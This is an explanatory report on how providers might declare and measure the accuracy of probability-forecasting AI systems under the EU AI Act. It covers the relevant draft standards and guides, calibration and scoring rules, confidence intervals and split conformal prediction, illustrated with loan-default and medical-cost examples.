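The draft's definition of a metric does not oblige anyone to report it. The draft stresses that no metric suits every task, and that the right one depends on what counts as success. Its general rules may matter more in practice. If some outcomes are much rarer than others, evaluators must use a metric or weighting that corrects for the imbalance. The skin cancer app with its "99.8% accuracy" would break this rule if it reported only that figure. Evaluators must also make every quantitative metric fully reproducible.

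The draft describes its metrics as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions", which cannot on their own guarantee stable performance in other settings. A calibration error measured on one test set can therefore support the tested accuracy in the declaration, but it is not enough to support the expected accuracy. None of the draft's headings mentions confidence intervals, though its final clause covers the size and diversity of test data.

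According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, the draft standard is due for publication in March 2027 and does not yet have harmonised status under the AI Act. Even if the Commission later cites it, only providers of computer vision systems will benefit. It does not cover a credit model that uses income and repayment history.

The draft refers to ISO/IEC 4213, an international standard still in preparation, for ordinary metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. The existing version, ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, is a technical specification, which is less formal than a full standard, and covers only classification. The successor's title, as listed by Portail Qualité, adds regression, clustering and recommendation, so the new standard could apply to the health insurer's cost forecasts as well as to predictions of default.

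Under the Commission's request, a clause that merely refers to another standard can't be treated as covering the legal requirements that standard addresses. The draft's clause on accuracy, precision and recall consists entirely of such references, so following it would probably give a provider no presumption of conformity.

International standards have no effect of their own under the Act either. The Commission allows CEN and CENELEC to build on these standards only if the standards are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. The JRC mainly criticises existing ones because they tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the people AI affects.

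### Two documents on uncertainty itself

The most detailed document on predictive uncertainty is a German one, DIN SPEC 92005, *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning*, which dates from March 2024 and is free. The provider of a default model could use it as a technical checklist. The published contents list, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has twelve headings under "Requirements and recommendations". These include one each on statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence, and two on whether people can understand the uncertainty figures and the method behind them. The rest cover topics such as the sources of uncertainty, awareness of the situation in which the system operates, and integration into the wider system.

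An annex lists common calibration metrics and methods for correcting inaccurate uncertainty estimates. It covers categorical outputs, such as default or repayment, and continuous ones, such as medical costs. The two worked examples are a drone landing and traffic sign recognition, and the applications include detecting inputs unlike the training data. Most of this is about uncertainty in individual predictions rather than a declared level of accuracy.

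According to AI Standards Hub's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the document applies to fields including medicine and finance, but its scope excludes the uncertainty criteria needed for safety functions and health protection. A manufacturer could use the document to choose a calibration method for a safety component, but would need another source for the maximum acceptable calibration error.

DIN SPECs do not have the status of a standard, as *AI at work* (2021) explains, but they can serve as a basis for one. A consortium wrote DIN SPEC 92005 under a procedure for publicly available specifications. In Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, Michael Kläs, the consortium's deputy chairman, calls the specification a major step towards better management of uncertainty, while admitting to some bias.

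The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on ISO/IEC TS 25223, which would give guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification throughout an AI system's life. *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, the proposal on the consultation site of the British standards body BSI, argues that existing AI standards do not consider the subject in detail. It plans clauses on terminology (3), the main aspects of uncertainty quantification (4), applications (5), approaches and their characteristics (6), and guidance and requirements (7), with use cases in an annex. DIN SPEC 92005 has almost the same structure, which suggests that the proposal was based on it.

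The standard has moved slowly. ISS's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, the Serbian standards institute's record, shows that it reached stage 20.00, the registration of a new project, on 6 August 2024. It does not appear to have advanced since. DIN's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* lists the project under a joint working group on functional safety, so the guidance may be aimed more at machines and vehicles than at credit scoring. The Commission did not request this standard, and its content would gain legal effect under the AI Act only if it were included in a European standard that the Commission cites.

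### The Spanish guide

The guide to the Act's accuracy requirement from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) is stricter about uncertainty than the Commission's request. It grew out of a pilot *regulatory sandbox*, a scheme in which companies work through the rules with official support. According to the guide, providers must document their model's uncertainty, meaning the model's confidence in its results. A later passage only recommends that outputs should "ideally" come with a measure of uncertainty.

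The guide presents the first point as part of maintaining accuracy throughout the system's lifecycle, which Article 15(1) requires. But Article 15(1) doesn't mention uncertainty, so the guide's "must" goes further than the text of the Act. However, Article 13 probably requires some information about uncertainty for a system that forecasts probabilities.

The guide is closer to the Act on measurement uncertainty. It includes "error margins" in what a provider must document under point 3 of Annex IV. It recommends statistical significance tests, so that a provider who claims one model is better than another can show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It also suggests that the provider use a *model card*, a structured summary of a model, to explain how it estimated the uncertainty of its metrics, for example with standard deviations or confidence intervals. The guide acknowledges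 that the model card goes beyond the legal minimum.

It suggests that a digital model card could include a slider that shows the accuracy metrics at different decision thresholds. This would suit a provider who leaves the threshold to the lender, because the lender could see how each threshold trades wrongful refusals against missed defaults before choosing one.

Such a file can easily omit calibration, as one of the guide's examples shows. A fictional provider's system classifies complaints as true or false, with a degree of probability. Its model card reports a table of right and wrong classifications, a measure from language modelling, and the area under the ROC curve, which measures discrimination. It also compares results across subsets of the validation data. None of these measures tests whether the stated probabilities are calibrated.

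AESIA's guide is not legally binding, and it states that it neither replaces nor develops the law. AESIA intended to update it after the Digital Omnibus was adopted and as European standards develop. The guide still names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy, a role that has since passed to Part 4. A provider could not be fined merely for ignoring the guide, nor use it to defend a misleading declaration. But it is a good indication of what a Spanish inspector might ask to see.

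### What metrologists add

Under Article 15(2), the Commission should cooperate with metrology authorities, among others, on ways of measuring accuracy. Metrologists, who study measurement, regard a measured value as incomplete without a statement of its uncertainty. Their main reference on how to provide one is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM).

By that standard, the default model's error rates need margins. In a test on 10,000 applicants like the lender's, the 95% margin would be about 0.8 percentage points either way for the 17.5% false positive rate. The margin for the 32% false negative rate would be wider, at about 4 points, because only 500 of the applicants default. A provider who declared both rates without margins would imply that the test had measured them equally well.

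Metrologists have also begun to work on the uncertainty of AI predictions. Mathmet, a European metrology network, chose AI and machine learning as a strategic topic after wide consultation. *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (2024) reports that modelling and evaluating uncertainty is a recurring issue in this field and matters for the trustworthiness and traceability of results. It lists the subject as an emerging need, so practice is not yet established.

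A classifier's uncertainty is hard to state because categories such as "default" and "repay" have no size, so they can't be given a plus-or-minus as a length can. Metrologists call such categories *nominal properties*. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025), which received funding through the UK's National Measurement System, addresses how to evaluate uncertainty for classifiers. It draws on the GUM, earlier work on nominal properties, and a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to stating the uncertainty of NIST's own measurement results.

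This approach treats the classifier as a measuring instrument and describes the uncertainty of its output for a single case, which is predictive uncertainty. Guidance from NIST or metrology institutes can help a provider show that its methods are sound, but it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

### The legal weight of each document

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Content on uncertainty | Legal effect for providers |
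|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's standardisation request | In force until 28 February 2027 | Not mentioned under accuracy, but requires reliable measurement | None directly; it is addressed to CEN and CENELEC |
| JRC brief | Published | Not mentioned under accuracy; expects reliable measurement and good reporting | None |
| prEN 18229-4, accuracy | Project open at DIN since August 2026; no public draft found | Unknown | None yet; presumption of conformity for what it covers, if cited |
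| prEN 18281, computer vision | Draft sent to enquiry in March 2026; publication planned for March 2027 | Defines expected calibration error | None yet; computer vision only, if cited |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 | Published; successor in preparation | AESIA refers to it for statistical significance tests | None on its own |
| ISO/IEC TS 25223 | Registered in August 2024; no later stage found | Planned guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification | None |
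| DIN SPEC 92005 | Published in March 2024 | Requirements and recommendations on calibration, overconfidence and related topics | None |
| AESIA guide | Published; revised in December 2025 | Providers must document model uncertainty and error margins | Not binding |
| GUM | Published | General method for stating measurement uncertainty | None under the AI Act |

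## Choosing and measuring accuracy metrics for a probability forecaster

Because no cited standard yet specifies which accuracy metrics to declare, the provider has to choose them based on what each one measures. Calibration is a natural first metric for a system that outputs probabilities, but it can't be the only one. The model that gives every applicant a 5% chance of default (the *constant model* from here on) is as well calibrated as the lender's model, which gives scores of 17% and 2%, but is much less useful.

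Two common measures show the difference. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, so lower is better. The constant model scores 0.0475 and the lender's model 0.0439. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher stated probability of default than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. The constant model ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The lender's model has an AUROC of about 0.75, because the defaulter has the higher probability in 56% of pairs and the two tie in another 38%.

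Improving a model's calibration can make it worse at its task. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which Gupta and Ramdas had adjusted the probabilities of image classifiers to improve their calibration. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, one adjustment cut the average calibration error of seven models by more than 90%, but it also cut the share of pictures they classified correctly from 77.5% to 48.3%. Gupta and Ramdas had reported a large improvement, but they had measured only calibration.

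That adjustment replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its *bin*, a range of similar probabilities. Pictures to which the original models gave different probabilities can therefore end up with the same one, which probably explains much of the loss. The result also depends on the definition of calibration. Resin checked one category at a time. On a stricter test of whether all 100 probabilities are right together, the adjusted models are also badly miscalibrated. A smoother adjustment improved calibration and kept accuracy at 77.3%.

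### Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

A *scoring rule* gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is *strictly proper* if only stating the true probability minimises the expected penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by giving dishonest forecasts.

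Suppose an applicant's true chance of default is 17% and the provider states a probability *q*. The expected Brier penalty is 0.17(1 − *q*)² + 0.83*q*², which simplifies to 0.1411 + (*q* − 0.17)² and is therefore lowest when *q* is 17%. A provider who states 10% to make the applicant look safer raises the expected penalty to 0.146. If the score used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, the expected penalty would be 0.17 + 0.66*q*, and the provider would minimize it by stating a 0% chance of default.

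The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If an applicant given a 2% probability of default does default, the penalty is 3.9, using natural logarithms. If the model had stated 0%, the penalty would be infinite, whereas the Brier penalty for a single probability never exceeds 1. The logarithmic score therefore suits uses in which false certainty is dangerous, although a few cases can dominate the average.

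All strictly proper rules rank the true probabilities first, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two such rules can rank flawed models in different orders, however much test data there is. The table below adds two models to the comparison. The doubled model predicts 34% and 4% where the lender's model predicts 17% and 2%. The detailed model splits the 17% group into 1,000 people with a 30% chance of default and 1,000 with a 4% chance.

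| Model | Calibrated? | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (5%) | Yes | 0.0475 | 0.199 | 0.50 |
| Lender's (17%, 2%) | Yes | 0.0439 | 0.170 | 0.75 |
| Doubled (34%, 4%) | No | 0.0500 | 0.189 | 0.75 |
| Detailed (30%, 4%, 2%) | Yes | 0.0405 | 0.156 | 0.78 |

The doubled model is worse than the constant model on the Brier score but better on the logarithmic score. A provider who chose the metric after testing could pick the one with the more favourable result, which is a good reason for Article 9(8) to require metrics defined in advance.

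For a forecast of an amount, such as a customer's medical costs, the usual metric is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). It is in effect the Brier score for the event "the cost will be *x* or less", added up over every possible *x*. Suppose a health insurer's system gives equal chances to costs of €1,000 and €3,000, and the actual cost is €3,000. For every amount between the two, the system gave a 50% chance to the cost being that amount or less, which turned out to be false. The squared error is therefore 0.25 across a range of €2,000, so the CRPS is €500. A single forecast of €2,000 would have scored €1,000, because the CRPS of a single figure is its distance from the outcome. The score is in euros, so an insurer can relate it to its own costs.

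### What makes up a Brier score

In 1973, Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into parts. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives the split in this form:

Brier score = *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − Σ *wᵢ*(*p̄* − *pᵢ*)² + Σ *wᵢ*(*pᵢ* − *p̂ᵢ*)²

Here *p̄* is the overall default rate, *wᵢ* is the share of applicants with score *i*, *pᵢ* is their observed default rate, and *p̂ᵢ* is the probability that the model stated for them. The formula's terms are, in order:

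- **Uncertainty** depends only on how common defaults are. With a 5% default rate it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, whatever the model. (This is a different quantity from both predictive and measurement uncertainty.)
- **Resolution** is how far the default rates of the score groups differ from the overall rate. For the lender's model it is 0.2 × 0.12² + 0.8 × 0.03² = 0.0036. Higher is better, so the formula subtracts it.
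- **Reliability** is the squared gap between stated and observed rates. Despite its name, lower is better, and a calibrated model scores zero.

The lender's model therefore scores 0.0475 − 0.0036 + 0 = 0.0439. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes resolution as the part of the uncertainty that the forecasts explain. For the lender's model, that is 0.0036 out of 0.0475, or about 7.6%. The constant model explains none of it, but its calibration result cannot show this because calibration concerns only the reliability term.

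| Case | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Lender's model | 0.0475 | 0.0036 | 0 | 0.0439 |
| Lender's model, if 250 people default in each group | 0.0475 | 0.0014 | 0.0005 | 0.0466 |
| Doubled model | 0.0475 | 0.0036 | 0.0061 | 0.0500 |
| Lender's model with its two scores swapped | 0.0475 | 0.0036 | 0.0225 | 0.0664 |

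The last row shows why declaring resolution alone is not enough. If a software fault gave the risky applicants 2% and the safe ones 17%, resolution would stay the same because the groups would still differ by as much as before. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is always wrong with complete certainty, yet has the highest possible resolution. AUROC would reveal the swapped forecasts by falling from 0.75 to 0.25.

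A Brier score also means little without the uncertainty term. If 1% of applicants defaulted, a constant forecast of 1% would score 0.0099, far better than the lender's model, without distinguishing between applicants. A provider should therefore declare the constant forecast's score next to its own. The same applies to the CRPS, since *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) shows that it can be split in a similar way.

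AUROC is a useful additional metric because it is easy to explain and does not depend on how common defaults are. But it measures only ranking, so the doubled model scores as well as the lender's. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also warn that it can make a model look too good when the event is very rare. Even at a 5% default rate, a lender whose model has an AUROC of 0.75 may be surprised to learn that 83% of the people it refuses would have repaid.

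AESIA prefers a precision-recall curve for unbalanced data, but *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends AUROC and treats both ROC and precision-recall curves as optional. A lender's simplest option is probably to state the precision of its refusals at each threshold.

### From probabilities to error rates

Calibrated probabilities determine the expected number of errors at any fixed threshold. A refused applicant with score *s* would have repaid with probability 1 − *s*, and an approved applicant with score *s* will default with probability *s*. Adding up these probabilities at a 10% threshold gives the lender's 1,660 wrongful refusals (a false positive rate of 17.5%) and 160 missed defaults (a false negative rate of 32%).

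A lender who chooses the threshold itself needs to see the error rates at several. The detailed model shows how much can depend on the choice:

| Refuse applicants at or above | Refused | Would have repaid | False positive rate | Missed defaults | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 3% | 2,000 | 1,660 | 17.5% | 160 | 32% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 7.4% | 200 | 40% |
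| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 500 | 100% |

If the lender raises the threshold from 3% to 10%, it wrongly refuses 960 fewer people but misses 40 more defaults. The lender could not learn this from the Brier score or AUROC, because each is a single figure that does not depend on the threshold.

The provider can work out a reasonable range of thresholds from how bad each type of error is. If probabilities are calibrated, refusing people at threshold *t* makes sense when a missed default is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A threshold of 10% implies a ratio of 9, and one of 17% implies about 4.9, the ratio at which refusing the whole 17% group becomes worthwhile. If lenders typically put the ratio between 4 and 19, the provider should report results for thresholds from 5% to 20%.

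*Net benefit* combines the two kinds of error on this basis. It is the number of defaulters refused, minus the number of good borrowers refused multiplied by *t*/(1 − *t*), all divided by the number of applicants. At 10%, the lender's model has a net benefit of (340 − 1,660/9)/10,000, or about 0.016. That is equivalent to catching 156 defaulters among 10,000 applicants without refusing any good borrowers. Approving everybody has a net benefit of zero, and refusing everybody about −0.056. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* recommends plotting net benefit over a range of relevant thresholds, alongside these two policies. A regulator who cares about wrongful refusals will also want the separate error rates, because net benefit combines both kinds of error into one number.

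Error rates can't replace a calibration result either. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, notes that metrics tied to a threshold provide no information on calibration. With the doubled model and a 20% threshold, the lender would refuse exactly the same people as with its own model and a 10% threshold, so the counted error rates are identical. But the doubled model predicts 1,000 defaults where 500 will occur, and a lender who used its probabilities to set aside money for losses would set aside twice as much as needed.

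### How to measure calibration

The basic tool is the *reliability diagram*, which plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal. The diagram for the lender's model has only two points, one for each score. The provider can add a margin of error to each, giving 17% plus or minus 1.6 percentage points and 2% plus or minus 0.3 percentage points.

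Most models give nearly every applicant a slightly different probability, such as 16.8% or 17.3%, so no group of applicants has exactly the same score. The usual solution is to sort applicants into bins by predicted probability and calculate the expected calibration error, which is the weighted average gap between stated and observed rates across the bins.

If 250 people default in each of the lender's two groups, the gaps are 4.5 points in the 17% group and about 1.1 points in the 2% group, so the expected calibration error is 1.8 points. The model overstates the risk in one group and understates it in the other, but this figure doesn't show that. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* therefore treats such summaries as optional.

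Binned calibration error also tends to be too high in small samples, because chance alone produces gaps between stated and observed rates. With 10,000 test applicants, the lender's model would show an average error of about 0.23 points even if it were perfectly calibrated. With 1,000 applicants, the figure would be about 0.74 points. If a provider declares "a calibration error of 0.7 points" without the size of the test set, readers can't tell whether the error reflects miscalibration or chance.

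The constant model would do better, with an average error of about 0.17 points on 10,000 applicants, because it gives every applicant the same forecast and so chance can affect only one group. More generally, *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that replacing all of a model's forecasts with their average never worsens its score on any earlier calibration measure, and often improves it. A provider judged only on measured calibration would therefore have an incentive to make its model less informative.

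Hartline and colleagues propose a measure without this incentive. It splits the probabilities into two bins at a random boundary, squares the total error in each bin, and averages the result over all possible boundaries. Stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. This removes the reward for vague forecasts but does little to penalise them. On the lender's 10,000 applicants, the constant model and the lender's model would have the same expected error, so even a truthful calibration measure needs to be used with a measure of discrimination.

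The number of bins also affects the estimate. More bins leave fewer cases in each, which increases the upward bias, while fewer bins can hide real errors because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026), no method can reliably estimate the true calibration error for every possible model, whatever the number of bins or the size of the test set, without some assumption about how smoothly the errors vary with the stated probability.

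Recent work offers several ways to avoid choosing bins by hand:

- **Isotonic regression** assumes that observed default rates never fall as stated probabilities rise, and lets the data determine the bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses it to draw reliability diagrams and to split scores. For a model with a few distinct scores and rising default rates, such as the lender's, the results match Murphy's.
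- **RankECE**, the method of Chatterjee and Barber, sorts the test cases by stated probability, multiplies each case's error by its neighbour's, and averages the products. Errors that are pure chance tend to cancel, while neighbours that err in the same direction push the average up.
- **V-ECE**, from Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, learns a correction to the probabilities from some of the test cases and checks how much it helps on the rest. The improvement is the estimated calibration error.

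In simulations and on product reviews, rankECE was closer to the true error than ordinary binning was. However, its assumption-free guarantee is loose, placing the estimate within about 0.03 of its expected value 95% of the time with 10,000 cases. Because rankECE measures squared error, 0.03 corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points. The method's approximate statistical test for perfect calibration is likely to be more useful to a lender.

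Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that fitted and measured the error on the same cases overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, while variants of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. V-ECE usually underestimates the error. Its typical estimate was 84% of the true average gap and 37% of the true squared gap. An authority should therefore be more cautious about a low V-ECE figure than about a low figure from an ordinary binned estimate, which usually overstates the error.

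Berta and colleagues found that 15 bins with equal numbers of cases estimated the average gap about as accurately as the standard version of V-ECE. For a yes-or-no forecast, a provider can reasonably use such bins, state how many, and show the diagram. V-ECE can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence. In the example with 250 defaults in each group, half of the 1.8 points would come from too much confidence that the 2% group will repay, and half from too little confidence that the 17% group will. The lender would lose more money than expected on the first group and might wrongly refuse people in the second.

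Whatever the method, the provider must correct the probabilities using different cases from those on which it measures calibration. If it replaced 17% and 2% with the default rates in its test set, the measured error on that set would be zero. AESIA similarly warns against tuning a model with test data, which typically inflates its measured accuracy. The provider should also choose any recommended threshold using cases outside the test set.

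### How certain the declared figures are

The lender's false negative rate of 32% is estimated from only 500 defaults. Its standard error is the square root of 0.32 × 0.68/500, or about 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 36%. With a test set of 1,000 applicants and 50 defaults, the interval would run from 19% to 45%, which is too wide to be very useful. The provider would need about 2,100 defaults, or roughly 42,000 applicants, to reduce the margin of error to 2 percentage points.

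For averages such as the Brier score, *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) shows the standard method for calculating a margin of error, which is to divide the standard deviation of the penalties for individual cases by the square root of the number of cases and multiply by 1.96. The lender's Brier score is 0.0439 plus or minus 0.0033. This range barely excludes the constant model's 0.0475, so the lender's model may seem hardly better than no model.

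But that comparison understates the evidence, because both models are scored on the same applicants, and both scores get worse when unusually many people default. Averaging the difference between the two penalties for each applicant gives an improvement of 0.0036 plus or minus 0.0008, which is clearly more than zero. A provider who claims that its model beats a constant forecast or a competitor's model should give the interval for the difference.

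*Bootstrapping* works for almost any metric, including those without a simple formula. The provider draws 10,000 cases at random from its 10,000 test cases, with repeats allowed, and computes the metric on them. It does this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For the lender's AUROC, this should give an interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.77.

*Explainable machine learning for neoplasms diagnosis via electrocardiograms* evaluates a model that detects tumours from heart recordings. It reports AUROC, with intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples, on both an internal test set and an external dataset. The calibration curves cover only the internal test set, so they don't show whether the stated probabilities hold at another hospital.

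These calculations assume the test cases are independent, which fails if the same person appears more than once. Someone who applies for two loans and loses their job may default on both. If the 500 defaults came from 250 people with two each, and the model always gave both applications the same score, the test would contain only 250 independent results. The interval for the false negative rate would then widen to about 26% to 38%. Drawing people rather than applications in the bootstrap, and including all of each person's applications, accounts for this dependence.

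The provider also has to keep each person's cases together when it divides data between training and testing. Otherwise, the model may do well on a test applicant partly because it was trained on that person's other loan. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss this problem when a melanoma patient has several images. They argue that splitting by patient gives a better idea of how the system will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the sets by image features.

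An interval can also change whether a system passes its test. Suppose the provider decided beforehand that the model must miss no more than a third of defaults. The estimate of 32% is within that limit, but the upper end of the interval exceeds it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues leave open how much of the interval should meet the required level. Requiring the whole interval to meet it is more cautious and also encourages providers to collect enough data. In either case, the provider should choose the rule before the test.

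### A minimum set of metrics to declare

No authority has prescribed a set of metrics for probability forecasters. The metrics listed in AESIA's guide for binary classifiers include accuracy, the confusion matrix, the F1 score and AUROC, but not the Brier score or a calibration error. The logarithmic score appears elsewhere in the guide, under another name, as a training objective.

The following metrics are a reasonable minimum for the lender's model. The figures assume a test on 10,000 applicants in which each group defaults at exactly the stated rate. The provider should also report results for relevant groups of people.

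| What to declare | Lender's model | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test cases, people and defaults | 10,000 applications from 10,000 people; 500 defaults | Shows how much evidence supports the other figures |
| Applicants and observed default rate at each score, or a reliability diagram | 2,000 at 17% (±1.6 points); 8,000 at 2% (±0.3 points) | Shows whether the probabilities mean what they say, and in which direction any errors lie |
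| Brier score beside that of a constant forecast | 0.0439 against 0.0475; improvement 0.0036 (±0.0008) | Combines calibration and discrimination, and exposes a calibrated but useless model |
| AUROC | 0.75 (0.73 to 0.77) | Shows how well the model ranks applicants, whatever the threshold |
| False positive and false negative rates at each plausible threshold, counted on test cases | At 10%: 17.5% (±0.8 points) and 32% (28% to 36%) | Shows how many people a decision would affect wrongly |
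| Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, at the same thresholds | At 10%: 17% (±1.6 points) | Shows how often a refusal is justified, which AUROC can obscure when defaults are rare |

For a system that forecasts amounts, the CRPS replaces the Brier score, and the baseline for comparison is a forecast that always gives the overall distribution. AUROC and error rates apply only if someone turns the forecast into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refuse cover to customers with high expected costs.

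## What a conformal interval can and cannot document

A provider whose system forecasts amounts can use conformal prediction to put an interval around each forecast. These intervals provably contain the actual amount in a chosen share of cases, on average, whatever model produced the forecasts. Reporting "90% coverage" in an accuracy declaration therefore doesn't show how accurate the model is, because the provider chose the 90% and a much worse model would reach it too.

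### Split conformal prediction step by step

The most common version is *split* conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present as a short recipe. Suppose a provider sells a health insurer a system that forecasts each customer's claims for the coming year. To produce 90% intervals, the provider does the following:

1. It trains the model on one group of past customers.
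2. It runs the finished model on a second group, the *calibration set*, and records how many euros each forecast was off by, in either direction.
3. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If there are *n* of them, it picks the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new customer, it adds that error to the forecast and subtracts it from the forecast. The two results are the ends of the interval.

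("Calibration" here means setting the width of the intervals. It has little to do with whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies.)

A calibration set of only 19 customers might have errors of €40, 90, 130, 180, 220, 270, 310, 380, 450, 520, 600, 690, 800, 930, 1,100, 1,350, 1,700, 2,400 and 6,800. Since 0.9 × (19 + 1) is 18, the provider picks the 18th smallest error, €2,400. A forecast of €3,000 then gets an interval from €600 to €5,400. A forecast of €1,500 gets one from zero to €3,900, because claims can't be negative.

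With 1,000 calibration customers, 0.9 × 1,001 is 900.9, so the provider rounds up and picks the 901st smallest error, say €2,500. With fewer than nine customers, the required rank exceeds the number of errors, and only an infinitely wide interval would guarantee 90% coverage.

Adding and subtracting the same amount for every customer is crude, because a healthy 25-year-old's claims are easier to predict than those of someone with kidney disease. The provider can divide each error by the model's estimate of how variable that customer's claims are, then multiply the resulting margin by the new customer's estimate. Or it can start with a model that forecasts a lower and an upper limit, and use the calibration set to move both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount (*conformalized quantile regression*). All these methods give the same average guarantee, but they differ in how wide the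 intervals are and which customers they suit.

The guarantee requires the provider not to use the calibration set until the model is final. If the provider tries two models on the calibration customers and keeps the one with the smaller errors, the proof no longer applies.

### Why the average coverage is 90%

The proof assumes only exchangeability. If the new customer and the 19 calibration customers are exchangeable and no two of their errors are equal, the new customer's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval contains the new customer's actual claims exactly when the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error. That happens exactly when the new error is among the 18 smallest of all 20, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

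If the provider picks the *k*th smallest of *n* errors, the probability is *k*/(*n* + 1). Rounding *k* up to a whole number ensures that this is at least 90%. With 1,000 calibration customers, it is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. Ties between errors can only raise the probability.

The argument holds for any quality of model and any distribution of claims, but it assumes that next year's customers resemble the calibration customers. It fails if, for example, hospital prices rise after calibration.

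### Coverage for one calibration set

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the provider might have drawn. In practice the provider draws one, and that set determines the interval widths in the system the insurer buys. If the 1,000 customers in that set happened to be unusually easy to predict, the 901st error is too small, and the system will cover fewer than 90% of future customers until the provider changes that setting.

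Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the actual coverage when the errors have no ties. It is Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*), a bell-like curve between 0 and 1. This requires the cases to be independent draws from one population, a somewhat stronger assumption than exchangeability. For 1,000 calibration customers, the distribution is Beta(901, 100), with a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. The actual coverage will lie between 88.1% and 91.8% about 95% of the time, and it has a 48% chance of being below 90%.

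| Calibration customers | Error the provider picks | Standard deviation of actual coverage | Chance that actual coverage is below 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th smallest | 6.5 points | 32% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 2.1 points | 16% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 0.95 points | 2% |
| 10,000 | 9,001st smallest | 0.3 points | Almost none |

The average guarantee holds in every row, even the first. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that this guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, not how often a provider gets coverage well below it. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an extreme case with *full* conformal prediction, a version that doesn't set calibration cases aside. With a deliberately perverse way of scoring errors, nearly 10% of the data sets a provider might draw produce a system with zero coverage, although average coverage is still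 90%.

A provider that wants to promise coverage for the system it actually sells can use a slightly larger error. With 1,000 calibration customers, the 916th smallest error gives 95% confidence that the actual coverage is at least 90%. The Act doesn't require this. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on how regulators might treat compliance as a statistical claim, notes that the Act sets no confidence level for such claims. The provider has to choose a level and disclose it.

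The table also helps assess the calibrated_explanations guide, which recommends at least 200 calibration cases and considers a system well calibrated if its measured coverage is less than two percentage points from the target. With 200 calibration cases, a faultless system would fail that test about a third of the time, even if the provider measured its coverage on unlimited test cases.

Measured coverage also varies with the test set. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows that the number of covered cases in a test set follows a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for random variation in both the calibration set and the test set. With 1,000 calibration customers and 1,000 test customers, the standard deviation of measured coverage is about 1.3 points, so results between 87% and 93% are normal. An authority that finds 88% coverage in a provider's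 file has no reason to suspect a fault. If it finds 85%, it should ask whether the software has an error or the test customers differ from the calibration customers.

### Coverage and width

Suppose a competitor sells the insurer a model that forecasts the same amount for every customer. Its errors are larger, and the 901st smallest is €5,800 instead of €2,500. Both providers can truthfully declare 90% coverage, but the competitor's intervals are more than twice as wide.

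A system can reach its target coverage without using any information about the customer. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe one that answers, with 90% probability, that any amount is possible, and otherwise gives an empty interval. Its coverage is exactly 90% for every kind of customer.

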